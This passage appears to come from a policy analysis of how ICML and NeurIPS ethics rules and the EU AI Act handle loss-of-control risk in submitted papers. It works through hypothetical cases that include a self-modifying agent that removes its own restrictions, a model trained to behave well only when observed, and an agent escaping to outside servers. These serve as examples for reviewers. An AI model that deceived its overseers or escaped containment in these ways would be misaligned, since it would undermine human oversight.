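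| Analysis of bias | Ideally included | Ideally included, if feasible and within a reasonable scope |
| EU AI Act | Not mentioned | Authors must comply where it applies |

All of these changes except the line on the EU AI Act give authors less to do. On weapons, for example, ICML in 2024 expected a team with a new drone targeting system to recommend ways to reduce the danger. Now the team must discuss the risks, but recommendations are optional.

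ICML didn't give a reason for the new wording on the page. The only update it logged there is a July 2025 statement about hidden prompts. The revision notes on ICML's 2025 call for papers concern reviewing duties and a link to advice on impact statements.

Most of the additions limit the duty to what is "reasonable", "feasible" or within the "scope" of the work, so the organisers may have wanted to stop reviewers from asking for analysis that authors couldn't provide. The timing fits this explanation. Kolter, Heller and colleagues (2023), in *ICML 2024*, announced that ICML was setting up an ethics review committee for the 2024 conference, so the 2025 organisers were the first who could revise the rules after a full round of ethics review. But this explanation is a guess, and we don't know from it whether anyone considered catastrophic risks when drafting the exception.

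For 2026, ICML replaced *Publication Ethics* with two pages, one on research ethics and one on peer review. It kept the 2025 duty word for word, including the sentence on general-purpose methods. The year menu on ICML's site ends at 2026, so the 2026 wording is the latest. The new program chairs could still change or drop the exception for 2027.

### What the general-purpose clause sets aside

Authors only have to discuss risks that are "directly associated" with their work. The phrase seems to cover risks that are specific to a paper and exclude those it shares with machine learning in general. If it covered only harms that don't depend on anyone else's decision, a paper on a weapon would have no direct risks, because someone always has to use the weapon. But ICML gives weapons as an example of what authors should discuss.

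On this reading, a paper that presents an electricity controller has to address the risk of a blackout, and one that presents an agent able to copy itself between servers has to address the risk that it escapes. A paper on a slightly faster optimisation algorithm would not have to address loss of control, because its connection to that risk is much the same as that of many other papers. The word "directly" also makes it hard to raise the combined effect of many papers, which NeurIPS discussed in its 2023 reviewer guidelines.

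In its clause on general-purpose methods, ICML also accepts that some risks "may fall outside the reasonable scope of the research", particularly when people apply such methods in "unforeseeable or speculative ways".

The adjectives describe applications of the method, not their consequences. Suppose a paper presents a better way of training agents to complete long tasks. The obvious application, training such agents, is neither unforeseeable nor speculative, though the risk that one would escape its developers' control may be speculative. Taken literally, the clause doesn't cover this case. It would cover the use of a rainfall-forecasting method to guide missiles, if nobody had reason to expect that use.

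An author could fairly reply that ICML wrote "particularly", so speculative applications are only the main example of a risk outside the scope, and a speculative outcome is similar enough to be excluded too. Calling loss of control "unforeseeable" is harder to defend, since a group of international experts has published a definition of it and discussed how it could happen. But experts disagree about how likely it is, so an author will often have a stronger case for calling it "speculative".

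ICML also didn't fully exempt authors from discussing these risks. It wrote that authors need not address them "comprehensively", a word it could have left out if it had wanted to excuse authors altogether. A reviewer can therefore still ask for a sentence or two, such as an acknowledgement that a training method could help agents act for longer without supervision, but can't reasonably insist on a detailed analysis with estimates of likelihood and a plan for safeguards. An author who wants to write nothing can also argue that a risk really outside the scope of the research shouldn't need even a sentence.

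Like NeurIPS's exemption for foundational research, the clause doesn't distinguish between minor and severe harms. The word "reasonable" leaves room to argue that the discussion should be broader when the possible harm is greater, but ICML doesn't make this argument.

### The impact statement

In its call for papers, ICML also requires authors to state the "potential broader impact of their work", including its ethical aspects and future societal consequences. The statement goes in a separate section before the references and doesn't count toward the page limit.

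ICML has required an impact statement since 2024. In 2023, it only asked authors, in its paper guidelines, whether they had discussed potential negative impacts. It gave disinformation, privacy and fairness as examples and suggested considering harm from "intended use or misuse". That wording doesn't clearly cover a system that fails while people are using it as intended, which is how the electricity controller causes a blackout.

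ICML's impact statement requirement takes almost all of its wording from NeurIPS, which had the same requirement in 2020. Ofer (2020), in *The recent NeurIPS call for papers requires authors to include a statement*, quoted the NeurIPS rule when it was new. NeurIPS also told authors to discuss both positive and negative outcomes, which ICML didn't copy. According to Boyarskaya, Olteanu and Crawford (2020), in *Overcoming Failures of Imagination in AI Infused System Development and Deployment*, NeurIPS also asked for "potential nefarious uses and the consequences of failure".

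The last of these prompts would have been useful for identifying catastrophic risks. An author who has to describe the consequences of failure will probably think of a blackout sooner than one who has to describe "societal consequences" in general. Boyarskaya and colleagues consider failures of imagination a key obstacle to anticipating risks, and ICML's general wording does little to help authors overcome them.

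The phrase "future societal consequences" sets no limit on how distant, indirect or unlikely a consequence may be. Read alone, it is broad enough to cover loss of control, even for a paper that presents a general-purpose method. This makes it ICML's broadest rule for authors. But in the same paragraph, ICML lets authors meet the requirement without discussing any consequences.

### The ready-made statement

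ICML doesn't require a substantial discussion if a paper's ethical impacts and expected societal implications are "well established when advancing the field of machine learning". Authors may instead copy a ready-made statement that the paper's goal is to advance machine learning and that the work has many potential societal consequences, "none of which we feel must be specifically highlighted here".

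Kolter and colleagues said the template was for papers without explicit ethical implications beyond those of machine learning in general. A team can probably use it for a faster optimisation algorithm, but clearly not for a generator of toxic molecules.

It is harder to say whether loss of control is a "well established" implication of advancing the field. If it is, a team with a new training method may copy the statement because so many other papers carry the same risk. If it isn't, the team can't rely on that condition and ought to write something specific, but it could then turn to the research ethics rules and call the risk speculative. Together, the two texts allow authors to say little about a risk because it is either too familiar or too uncertain. An author can't consistently make both arguments about the same risk, so a reviewer could ask which one applies.

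The word "expected" also supports the author's case for using the ready-made text, because people usually don't expect an event with a one-in-a-thousand chance, even if it would kill thousands. A reviewer could answer that the statement must cover "potential" impact, which includes unlikely events, but ICML used "expected" to define when the ready-made text is enough.

Authors who use a dataset with copyrighted material should acknowledge and address this in the impact statement, so the ready-made text isn't enough for them. A paper that trains a model on copyrighted novels therefore needs a more specific statement than a paper whose training method could make AI agents harder to control.

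ICML encourages authors to consider whether their paper needs more than the template, and warns that the statement "will be apparent" if someone later flags the paper. The warning gives authors some reason to be careful, but only if a flag seems likely. Using the template is still more candid than answering "N/A" on the NeurIPS checklist, because the author admits that the work has consequences.

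In 2025, ICML decided not to reject papers without review for lacking the required impact statement, but it told authors that reviewers could consider the omission. The ICML FAQ for 2026 doesn't include this reassurance, so authors couldn't count on the same leniency. Position papers, which argue for a viewpoint instead of reporting new results, don't need a statement, but ICML expects the paper itself to explain the impact.

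ICML links to "this post written for NeurIPS 2020" for "tips" on writing the statement. It added the link to the 2025 call in May 2025, more than three months after the submission deadline, so ICML 2026 was the first conference whose authors could use it when submitting. The call doesn't give the post's author or title. It could be either of two posts that NeurIPS recommended in 2020, one by the computer scientist Brent Hecht and the other from the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation. If the post discusses long-term or extreme risks, it could give a conscientious author ideas, but a reviewer couldn't treat it as a rule because ICML offers it only as advice.

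### The EU AI Act's bans and its duties on systemic risk

Under Legal Compliance, ICML makes authors responsible for complying "where applicable" with the EU AI Act, the European Union's main law on artificial intelligence. It then lists eight kinds of AI system that the Act prohibits:

- systems that manipulate people's decisions subliminally or deceptively and cause significant harm;
- systems that exploit vulnerabilities such as age or disability and cause significant harm;
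- systems that score people on their behaviour or personality and lead to unfavourable treatment;
- systems that predict from personality traits whether someone will commit a crime;
- systems that build facial recognition databases by scraping images indiscriminately;
- systems that infer emotions in workplaces or schools, with some exceptions;
- systems that use biometric data to infer traits such as race or political opinions;
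- systems that collect biometric information in public in real time for law enforcement, with narrow exceptions.

ICML seems to have reused the passage from 2025 without revising it, since it still writes on the page for its July 2026 conference that the ban "comes into force on February 2, 2025".

The list is mostly about how companies and governments treat individuals. No entry mentions mass casualties or systems beyond human control. The first entry could perhaps cover an agent that deceives its overseers into leaving it running and then does serious damage. That would be a strained reading, because the entry reads more naturally as a ban on systems that somebody builds or uses to manipulate people.

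The Act also has duties that come much closer to the subject, and ICML doesn't reproduce them. They apply to providers of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk, meaning the companies behind the most advanced models. The EU's Code of Practice describes one way to fulfil these duties. Under its safety chapter, as CSET explains, providers must always assess four risks:

- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats;
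- loss of control;
- cyber offence;
- harmful manipulation.

Providers estimate how likely and how severe each risk is and decide whether it is acceptable. If it isn't, they work to reduce it and reassess it until it is. ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025) notes that providers must also look for other systemic risks, such as major accidents. The Code of Practice therefore covers all three routes to catastrophe and explicitly mentions loss of control.

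However, the European Commission's *Safety and Security Chapter* (2025) doesn't bind ordinary authors. It is "only relevant for providers of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk", and the chairs and vice-chairs who led the drafting gave OpenAI's o3 as an example of such a model. A doctoral student who publishes a new training method isn't a provider of such a model. The chairs and vice-chairs also described the Code as voluntary, so a provider must fulfil the Act's duties but can choose another way to do so.

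If an employee of a provider submits a paper about one of its models, the Act's duties on systemic risk could apply under ICML's phrase "where applicable", because ICML refers to the whole Act, not just its list of bans. But reviewers would have trouble applying them, since double-blind reviewing hides the authors' employer. The duties also fall on the company, which answers to European regulators and not to a conference. The same problem arises with California's SB 53, although ICML asks authors for evidence, "where appropriate", that they followed local law.

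Article 2(6) of the EU AI Act also exempts systems and models developed and put into service "for the sole purpose of scientific research and development". Recital 25, part of the introductory text that explains the law's aims, adds that product-oriented research and testing should also be exempt until a system is on the market or in service. Most prototypes in ICML papers are probably exempt for one of these reasons. A model that a company also sells is not exempt, because research isn't its sole purpose. The exemption also weakens ICML's list of bans, since the bans don't apply to a prototype built only for an experiment.

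The recital in the EU AI Act ends by stating that all research should follow "recognised ethical and professional standards for scientific research". It doesn't specify these standards, but the ethics rules of a leading conference are a plausible candidate. EU lawmakers thus rely partly on the profession's own rules for experiments that could lead to loss of control, while ICML's Legal Compliance category refers authors back to the law.

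### What the referral to the NeurIPS Code adds

ICML's referral to the NeurIPS Code "for a fuller discussion of these categories" is most useful for accidents. ICML's only example under Privacy and Security concerns personal data, but the Code mentions "serious accidents" under security, so a reviewer can argue that ICML's category covers them too. The Code's Safety clause, which covers technology that could injure or kill people, can also help explain what "Inappropriate Potential Applications & Impact" includes.

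ICML adapted its rules from the Code but left safety out. The organisers may have done this deliberately, or they may have thought that their broad heading already covered it. The referral slightly favours the second explanation, because it would be odd to send readers to a fuller discussion and expect them to ignore one of its main subjects.

The Code is only an aid to interpretation, though. If an author relies on the clause about general-purpose methods, a reviewer can't override it by citing the broader NeurIPS duty to communicate "known or anticipated consequences". ICML's clause is more specific, and ICML added it after NeurIPS adopted the Code.

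The referral also doesn't extend to ICML the NeurIPS ban on research whose primary goal is to make weapons deadlier. ICML deals with weapons in its own example and asks only for a thoughtful discussion. A ban would be a large rule to add through a suggestion for further reading. The program chairs could still reject a paper with that goal as an extreme case.

The Code has no explicit rule on loss of control that ICML could borrow. A reviewer would have to argue that ICML's category includes the Safety clause and that the clause covers AI systems that act on their own, and an author could dispute either claim.

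## Could a reviewer flag a paper because it risks loss of control?

A reviewer at either conference may flag a paper because it risks loss of control, and doesn't have to prove that the authors broke a rule. Getting the authors to discuss the risk is harder, especially at ICML, where an area chair can dismiss the flag before any ethics reviewer sees it. The program chairs could reject the paper on ethical grounds, but they probably won't unless the authors did something worse than fail to discuss the risk.

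### Raising the risk

NeurIPS gives three slightly different grounds for flagging a paper in its 2026 handbook. Under the general policy, reviewers and area chairs may flag "potential violations" of the Code of Ethics. In the advice to reviewers, "ethics-related concerns" about a paper's content are enough. On the review form, NeurIPS asks reviewers to flag a paper if it has "ethical issues" and refers them to the Code for guidance.

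The difference matters because the Code forbids very little that could lead to loss of control. Under the general policy, a reviewer would have to argue that the authors may have neglected a duty, such as considering foreseeable situations in which their agent could injure people. Under the other two passages, the reviewer can base the flag on the danger itself. Reviewers will probably follow the form's broader wording, since that is where they raise the flag. Even the general policy requires only a potential violation.

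ICML asks reviewers to explain a flag in detail and to tick the areas of expertise that would be most useful in an ethics reviewer. A reviewer worried about loss of control can tick "Other", and perhaps also "Inappropriate Potential Applications & Impact", since ICML allows more than one. The lack of a safety category makes it harder to find the right ethics reviewer, because "Other" doesn't specify the expertise needed and the organisers have to rely on the written explanation.

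Neither form sets a minimum likelihood or severity of harm for flagging a paper. Flagging is also fairly ordinary, as NeurIPS (2023) counted 502 flagged papers that year.

### Commenting without a flag

A reviewer can also raise loss of control under "Limitations". Both conferences ask reviewers in that section whether the authors have adequately addressed their work's limitations and potential negative societal impact, and if not, how they could improve. NeurIPS also encourages reviewers to consider whether any critical points are missing. If a paper presents an agent that can copy itself, a reviewer might ask the authors what stops it from reaching outside servers.

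A comment under Limitations goes straight to the authors without an area chair's approval, and it becomes public with the rest of the review if the conference accepts the paper. Ethics reviews at NeurIPS become public only if an accepted paper's authors choose to publish them, and NeurIPS doesn't publicly label submissions as flagged. A reviewer who wants the field to see the concern may therefore do better to put it under Limitations, although perhaps nobody with relevant expertise will check it there. The reviewer can also flag the paper for ethics review.

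Both conferences tell reviewers to reward authors for being upfront about negative impacts rather than punish them. A team that admits its agent might be hard to shut down shouldn't lose marks for saying so. However, an author could object to a long comment about remote risks by citing the NeurIPS advice that a review should "focus on scientific content and clarity". The reviewer could reply by citing the 2026 call for ethics reviewers, in which NeurIPS expects ordinary reviewers to judge papers in the context of the Code as well as on technical merit.

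### How ICML's area chairs sort the flags

At ICML, the area chair decides what happens to a flag. In its instructions to area chairs, ICML (2026) has them choose one of four outcomes for each paper:

- no action, because the paper raises no concern or the concern isn't serious enough to discuss further;
- handling by the area chair, the reviewers and the authors;
- a full ethics review;
- an integrity review by the program chairs, for problems such as plagiarism.

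The biggest procedural obstacle to a flag about loss of control is that the rules allow some flags to be dismissed without action. ICML's example is a purely theoretical paper flagged because someone could use the theory for an unethical purpose. The area chair can dismiss the flag without further discussion if the contribution "could equally apply to many other applications". ICML applies the same rule to other flags with a "tenuous connection" to an ethical concern.

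This goes further than ICML's clause on general-purpose methods, which still lets a reviewer ask for a sentence or two. If the area chair dismisses the flag, the authors may not have to add even a sentence.

The test makes sense when a method has many uses and the reviewer objects to one of them, but it doesn't suit every concern about control. If a paper presents an agent built to copy itself between servers, the reviewer is worried about the copying, whatever the application. The area chair also has discretion, since ICML says only that such a flag "can" be dismissed.

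An area chair who isn't sure can send the paper to ethics review to find out "whether there is an issue at all". This is useful for loss of control, because many area chairs will never have studied it. At ICML, area chairs can also act on a paper that nobody has flagged, and may take no action only if they agree that it raises no concerns. If an area chair dismisses a reviewer's concern, the reviewer can raise it again in the discussion and, if that fails, contact the program chairs.

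The NeurIPS handbook has no comparable instruction to dismiss flags about general-purpose methods. Flagged papers go to an ethics review committee, and area chairs should make sure that "any questionable papers" are flagged. The NeurIPS call for ethics reviewers refers to concerns that "merit further attention", so someone may still screen out weak flags. But under the published procedures, a flag about loss of control is more likely to reach an ethics reviewer at NeurIPS than at ICML.

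### What an ethics reviewer can test

In its 2024 guidelines, NeurIPS asked ethics reviewers to "validate or disprove" the flagged concern, and expected them to find no problem with some papers.

A general claim about loss of control is almost impossible to test, because nobody can show in a two-week review period whether a paper brings uncontrollable AI slightly closer. A specific claim is much easier to test. If a reviewer writes that an agent can edit the file that limits its own permissions, an ethics reviewer can check the paper for this, ask whether the agent had internet access during the experiments, and judge whether the authors' precautions were good enough. So to write a useful flag, a reviewer would identify the system feature that causes concern, explain how people could lose control because of it, and suggest what the authors could do.

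Ethics reviewers can also raise concerns of their own. For example, a reviewer brought in to check a paper's use of personal data might report that the paper's agent has unrestricted access to a company's servers. NeurIPS advised ethics reviewers to tell authors clearly what they wanted, such as a discussion of a particular risk.

At ICML, the area chair can expect two ethics reviews from people with relevant expertise. ICML forwards each review as it arrives and tries to do so while the authors can still respond. If a paper is flagged under "Other", the area chair has to choose the most relevant area of concern before the paper goes out for ethics review, and the reviewers' expertise depends on that choice.

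### Whether the authors have to answer

NeurIPS gives authors an "opportunity to respond" to an ethics reviewer but doesn't require them to. Ignoring the comments would be unwise, because the main reviewers and the area chair take them into account. Authors can write up to 10,000 characters in reply to each review, but they can't upload a revised paper at that stage, so they can only promise to add a discussion. NeurIPS gives accepted papers an extra page in the final version and expects authors to update them in response to the reviewers.

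ICML gives ethics reviewers more influence over the final text. If they find reasonable mitigations, the area chair has to work with the authors to make sure the mitigations are carried out. For a paper about an agent, this could mean adding a paragraph on containment or holding back some of the code. Many cases will never reach an ethics reviewer, because ICML expects authors and ordinary reviewers to settle them through a fuller discussion of the risks.

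The ethics rules determine whether authors should discuss the risk before anyone complains, and the NeurIPS checklist puts little pressure on them to do so. NeurIPS lets authors answer "No" or "N/A", although they should explain why their paper doesn't address societal impact. A reviewer can criticise a poor explanation, but the answer itself is generally not grounds for rejection.

### Ethics and capabilities in the scores

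Both conferences use a six-point scale for the overall recommendation. The top two scores are for papers with "no unaddressed ethical considerations", and both conferences give a paper with unaddressed ethical considerations as an example of a 1. A reviewer who believes that the authors ignored a serious loss-of-control risk therefore shouldn't score the paper above 4, however good the science is.

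The conferences define a score of 2 slightly differently. ICML lists "incompletely addressed ethical considerations" as one of several alternative reasons. NeurIPS joins its examples with "and", so the paper it describes also has technical flaws, weak evaluation and inadequate reproducibility. The "and" may just be loose drafting, but a NeurIPS author could object to a 2 based only on a thin discussion of loss of control.

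Neither scale defines what counts as an ethical consideration. An author can argue that a risk isn't "unaddressed" if the rules excuse authors from addressing it. This argument is strong when the paper presents a general-purpose optimisation algorithm, but weak when it presents an agent designed to work without supervision.

Reviewers also rate a paper's significance, and neither conference has a separate rating for risk. ICML asks whether the paper advances "understanding, capabilities, or practice in machine learning". NeurIPS asks whether others are likely to use or build on its ideas. In its guidance on contribution types, NeurIPS also wants "Concept and Feasibility" papers, which present highly novel ideas, to have the potential to change paradigms or practice.

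Because ICML's wording uses "or", a safety study can score well by advancing understanding, and "capabilities" probably just means what machine learning can do. But a training method with thousands of possible uses gets credit for its significance, and an area chair can dismiss a flag about it because of those same uses. Reviewers don't have to lower a paper's significance rating if a new capability could be hard to control.

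### Rejection and other penalties

An ethical concern can contribute to an ordinary rejection, even if the case isn't extreme. Reviewers lower their scores, the area chair weighs their comments, and the paper ranks below others that are about as good. This is most likely to affect a borderline paper.

Under the current NeurIPS handbook, program chairs can also reject a paper on ethical grounds alone, but only in "extreme cases". The call for ethics reviewers limits such rejections to submissions that have "grossly violated" the Code. When NeurIPS rejected papers this way in the past, it gave the authors guidance and invited them to revise and resubmit. Under the 2023 guidelines, only area chairs could make these decisions.

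A duty to consider something is hard to grossly violate, because authors who write two weak sentences about shutting down their agent have still considered it. The program chairs would have a much stronger case for rejecting a paper if the experiment itself was reckless. For example, if a team let an agent break into other people's servers to see how far it would get, the paper would build on illegal activity, which the Code prohibits. The chairs could then reject it without deciding whether the Code covers loss of control.

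ICML's process depends more on whether the authors can fix the problem. If the ethics reviewers consider an issue "beyond remediation", one of the ethics chairs, who organise the ethics review, becomes a third reviewer and makes a recommendation. The program chairs then decide, with input from the area chair and that ethics chair. This could in theory apply to a method that makes agents much harder to control, because a better discussion of the risk wouldn't make the method safer. But ICML usually accepts a better discussion as a remedy, so the ethics reviewers would first have to conclude that it wouldn't be enough in this case.

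Rejection wouldn't keep a dangerous method secret either. NeurIPS allows authors to post preprints (public versions of papers that a conference hasn't accepted), so anyone may be able to read the method before a reviewer flags it.

Under its handbook, NeurIPS may revoke a paper's publication, contact the authors' institutions, share the authors' identities with sister conferences, and impose sanctions at future NeurIPS conferences. It also reserves the right to investigate after publication, but mentions only the Code of Conduct in that sentence, so it is unclear whether NeurIPS could reopen the case of a paper whose dangers became apparent later. If the authors had falsely claimed that their agent ran in isolation, the Code of Conduct would apply, because this would be a matter of research integrity.

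ICML's toughest penalties are for cheating in peer review. Its *Peer-review Ethics* allows desk rejection (rejection without a full review) of everything an author submitted if one paper contains a hidden prompt. ICML also lists violations of the call for papers, the author instructions and the peer-review rules as possible grounds for desk rejection, but it doesn't list violations of the research ethics rules. The call for papers requires an impact statement, so authors who forget it are more clearly at risk of desk rejection than authors who paste in the ready-made text and never think about loss of control.

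### An optimiser that halves training costs

Four hypothetical papers show how these rules work together. The first presents an optimiser, the algorithm that adjusts a model's weights during training, that halves the computing operations needed to get the same results. A reviewer worries that every developer could now train a more capable agent on the same budget. A model that used to need 1.6 × 10²⁶ operations could also be trained with 8 × 10²⁵, which would put it below the threshold for a frontier model in California's SB 53 even though it would be just as capable.

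At NeurIPS, the authors have to communicate the consequences they know of or anticipate. They know that training will become cheaper, since this is their main result, but they may not have anticipated that someone would spend the savings on a system that escapes human control. The Safety clause covers that outcome only if "their technology" includes whatever other people train with the optimiser. The Security clause is about applications, and the bans on research into deadlier weapons and on illegal activity aren't relevant. The Environment clause fits best, because cheaper training saves energy on each model but could lead people to train more of them.

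A paper on a generic optimisation algorithm probably falls under the NeurIPS checklist's exemption for foundational research, because the checklist gives such an algorithm as its example. The question on safeguards doesn't apply if the team releases no data or model. An ethics reviewer could still recommend adding a sentence about faster progress toward dangerous systems, but would more likely find no ethical concern.

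At ICML, the authors can probably use the ready-made impact statement, and the area chair can dismiss a flag because the contribution applies equally to many other uses. Realistically, the reviewer can only suggest adding a sentence under Limitations while rating the paper highly for significance.

The answer changes if the authors' own results involve control. If they trained agents with the new optimiser and found that these agents more often ignored instructions to stop, they would know about the consequence and would have to report it at NeurIPS. ICML's clause on speculative uses wouldn't help them either, because they had observed the problem.

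### An agent that improves its own code

The second paper presents an agent that rewrites its own program. The agent proposes a change, tests the new version on a set of programming tasks, and keeps the change if the score goes up. After a few hundred rounds, nobody on the team has read all the code.

Here the agent is the technology that the NeurIPS Safety clause refers to, so the authors should consider whether it could foreseeably hurt people as a side effect. They could say that the agent only repairs software in a closed environment. That would be a good answer for the experiment, but not for a version that other people download and connect to the internet. If the authors see a risk of serious accidents in that deployed version, the Security clause requires them to recommend or implement protection, though that clause probably doesn't cover an escape during the experiment.

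The checklist's exemption for foundational research is harder to justify for the paper on a self-modifying agent than for the optimiser paper, because the agent could lead quite directly to a program that removes its own restrictions. The question on safeguards for released models is less useful, because the team might release only the program built around someone else's model. A reviewer could still flag the paper and ask how a user would stop the agent. The "Governable AI" principle in the 2023 reviewer guidelines supports this question, but only as background.

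The reviewers might run the agent themselves. The NeurIPS handbook warns them that nobody has vetted submitted code for security, and recommends running it in a container, a virtual machine or a cloud instance cut off from the network. This advice covers all submitted code and doesn't mention loss of control, but it is the right precaution for this paper.

At ICML, the agent's risks are directly associated with the method because the agent is designed to change its own code. The authors should discuss how it might remove its own restrictions and what they did to prevent that, so the ready-made impact statement wouldn't be enough. An area chair would also have trouble dismissing a flag as tenuous, and would do better to ask for an ethics review than to settle a question outside their own field.

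An agent that automates AI research, by thinking of new training methods, running the experiments and writing up the results, is a more difficult case. Many of its results would resemble the optimiser paper, which the rules barely cover. The risk distinctive to the agent is passive loss of control, as people check less and less of its work. The NeurIPS duty to communicate anticipated consequences fits this risk better than the Safety clause does, because authors who advertise research without human supervision have clearly anticipated that people will supervise less. For the same reason, an ICML reviewer can argue that reduced oversight is directly associated with the method. At either conference, the reviewer could fairly ask for a discussion of who checks the results, but would have little basis for seeking rejection.

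### What published papers on such agents disclose

Three published papers on self-improving agents show what authors can reasonably write when they choose to discuss control. None is a confirmed NeurIPS or ICML paper, so they are not evidence of how reviewers at these conferences respond.

*Darwin Gödel Machine* (2025) presents an agent that modifies its own Python code to do better on coding benchmarks (standard sets of test problems). It appeared at ICLR 2026, another large machine learning conference. The paper warns in its safety section that if the benchmarks don't measure everything people want from an agent, including safety, self-modification "could amplify misalignment over successive generations". Misalignment here means a difference between what the agent does and what people want it to do.

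The researchers limited the changes to the agent's own code, monitored its performance and kept an archive that lets people trace each version back through earlier ones. They found no evidence of harmful or malicious behaviour. How reassuring that is about their experiment depends on how well their monitoring would have detected such behaviour. They also acknowledge that a rising benchmark score isn't evidence that an agent is safe.

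*Group-Evolving Agents* (2026) warns in its impact statement that agents which evolve as a group and share experience might evolve in directions "misaligned with human intent", or produce code so complex that people can't fully understand it. The team ran all its experiments in sandboxes, which are isolated environments that limit what a program can affect. It also suggested that such systems could learn to reduce their own biases. The team calls for "appropriate boundaries" but doesn't explain what these would be outside a sandbox, so a reviewer could reasonably ask for that explanation. The paper uses the heading ICML requires, "Impact Statement", but this alone doesn't show where the team submitted it.

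*Mendel Gödel Machine* (2026) gives the most concrete account of containment. Its agents had no network access and read-only access to the host computer's files. The paper warns that if such an agent were given access to live systems or outside services, unintended changes could spread in ways that are "hard to audit or reverse", so it calls for a new review of these limits before wider use. It also discusses misuse, such as writing malicious software.

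These disclosures weaken the argument that loss of control is too speculative for an author to discuss. All three papers connect the risk to a specific feature of the system, two of them in a few short paragraphs. Authors in general might not do the same, because people who build self-modifying agents have an unusually obvious reason to think about control. None of these passages estimates how likely an escape is, and neither conference's rules would require that.

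### A study that makes a model deceptive on purpose

In the third paper, a team trains a model to behave well when it seems to be observed and differently when it doesn't. The team wants to find out whether existing tests detect this difference and whether further training removes it. The research is about loss of control and is meant to reduce that risk.

The NeurIPS clause on deception requires the authors to say whether their approach could facilitate deceptive interactions that would cause harm. This is easy to do because the paper is about deception. Under the Safety clause, they should also consider misuse, because someone could use the same training to hide dangerous behaviour in a product. If applications of the technique could create vulnerabilities, the Security clause also requires them to recommend or implement protection. A method for detecting the behaviour would be a natural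 choice here.

Releasing the trained model would raise more questions than publishing the findings. If the model has a high risk for misuse, the authors need to use the checklist to describe their safeguards, such as limiting access to registered researchers. If the model deceived human volunteers rather than an automated test, the authors would also have had to go through their institution's review process. If the study exposed a weakness in another company's product, the authors should follow that company's disclosure procedure.

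ICML's rules would require a thoughtful discussion of the same risks, because those risks are directly associated with the method. The ready-made statement would be a poor choice for a paper about a specific societal risk. A reviewer could flag the paper under "Other". If the authors didn't plan to release the model, the area chair could probably resolve the flag by asking them to describe how they contained it.

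Reviewers may treat this paper more harshly than the optimiser paper simply because it uses alarming words. The optimiser may contribute more to the risk, but nothing in its abstract would prompt a flag. The instruction to reward candour about negative impacts partly protects the safety researchers. They can also argue that the study advances understanding, which counts toward significance at both conferences. The program chairs would have no ethical reason to reject the paper unless the team had been reckless, for instance by secretly testing the model on the public.

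### A drug-discovery model that could design poisons

The fourth paper presents a model that proposes new medicines and could, with a small change, propose toxic agents. The danger comes from a person misusing the model, so it would make little sense to flag the paper for loss of control. A reviewer would have good reason to flag it for the risk of mass casualties, and both sets of rules clearly apply.

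At NeurIPS, the authors have to consider this misuse under the Safety clause. They can't rely on the exemption for foundational research, because the path from the model to a harmful use is direct. If they release the model, they should restrict access to it and describe their safeguards. The ban on research into deadlier weapons doesn't apply, since the primary goal is to find medicines. It might have applied if the team had set out to find the most lethal molecule for a weapon.

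At ICML, a reviewer can flag the paper under "Inappropriate Potential Applications & Impact", and the authors have to discuss the risk. An area chair shouldn't dismiss the flag because of an argument the authors might make, that the model has many other applications and most are beneficial, since the model's specific ability to predict toxicity is what connects it to poisons.

Even in this clear case, an ethics reviewer would normally ask for changes first. These could include restricting access to the model or leaving dangerous details out of the paper. Rejection on ethical grounds becomes realistic if the authors insist on releasing the model without any safeguards, though the program chairs would still have to judge whether that was extreme enough to reject the paper.

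| Paper | What NeurIPS authors should do | What ICML authors should do | Likely result of a flag | Rejection on ethical grounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimiser that halves training costs | Probably nothing specific on loss of control | Probably use the ready-made statement | NeurIPS: probably no concern found; ICML: probably dismissed | Very unlikely |
| Agent that improves its own code or automates research | Consider injuries and accidents; disclose reduced oversight if they anticipate it | Discuss direct risks to control, at least briefly | Request for more on containment, shutdown or human checks | Unlikely without reckless experiments |
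| Safety study that induces deception | Disclose possible misuse; safeguard any risky model they release | Discuss the risks of the method and any release | Request for more on containment and access | Unlikely without reckless experiments |
| Drug-discovery model that could design toxic agents | Consider deadly misuse; safeguard the release | Discuss the risk thoughtfully and, if feasible, propose mitigation | Request for safeguards or restricted details | Possible if they refuse all safeguards |

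## What have ethics flags and impact statements been about in practice?

The ethics flags and impact statements that researchers have analysed are mostly about privacy, bias, surveillance, misinformation and data handling. No published analysis reports a flag about loss of control. The closest examples are two impact statements from 2021, one on biochemical weapons and one on AI agents that don't share human values. However, the detailed evidence comes from 2020 and 2021, before NeurIPS adopted its Code of Ethics, and the latest available count of flags is from 2023.

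### How many papers went to ethics review

NeurIPS tried out ethics review in 2020. Reviewers could flag any paper, but the organisers sent the ethics advisers only flagged papers with strong technical reviews. *Institutionalising Ethics in AI through Broader Impact Requirements* (Prunkl, Ashurst and colleagues, 2021) reports that 13 of that year's 9,467 submissions reached the advisers. The conference rejected four and accepted seven on conditions. According to the program chairs, quoted on the blog Computational Complexity (2021), some authors had to discuss risks and mitigations more clearly in their impact statement, and others had to make changes such as removing a problematic dataset. An area chair then checked the final version.

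In 2021, the NeurIPS organisers sent flagged papers to ethics review whether or not they were likely to be accepted, because they wanted authors to learn from the process. Bengio, Raji and colleagues (2021), in *A Retrospective on the NeurIPS 2021 Ethics Review Process*, counted 265 flagged papers among 9,122 submissions. They had recruited 105 ethics reviewers, who handled four or five papers each. The chairs conditionally accepted eight papers, all of which met the conditions. They rejected one on ethical grounds because its authors couldn't realistically make the required changes before the final deadline.

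| Year | Papers | Share of submissions | What NeurIPS counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 13 | 0.1% | Papers that went to ethics advisers |
| 2021 | 265 | 2.9% | Flagged main-track papers |
| 2022 | 474 | 4.37% | Flagged papers, including 419 in the main track |
| 2023 | 502 | 3.77% | Flagged papers |

*Reflections on the NeurIPS 2022 Ethics Review Process* (NeurIPS, 2022) gives the main-track figure for 2022, and the following year's NeurIPS report gives the two totals. These totals seem to include the Datasets and Benchmarks track, a separate track for papers that present new datasets and tests. The 2021 count excludes that track, so part of the increase in 2022 may reflect a change in what NeurIPS counted.

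A search found no NeurIPS counts of ethics flags for 2024 to 2026, and it is unclear whether ICML has published any. At the 2023 rate, the 21,575 main-track submissions to NeurIPS in 2025 would have drawn about 800 flags. Without a breakdown by subject, outsiders couldn't tell whether any concerned loss of control.

### What the 2021 flags were about

In 2021, reviewers who flagged a paper could choose from seven areas of expertise. Bengio and colleagues reported how many ethics reviewers and flagged papers each area had. An ethics reviewer or a paper could count in more than one area.

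| Area | Ethics reviewers | Flagged papers |
|---|---|---|
| Discrimination, bias and fairness | 92 | 34 |
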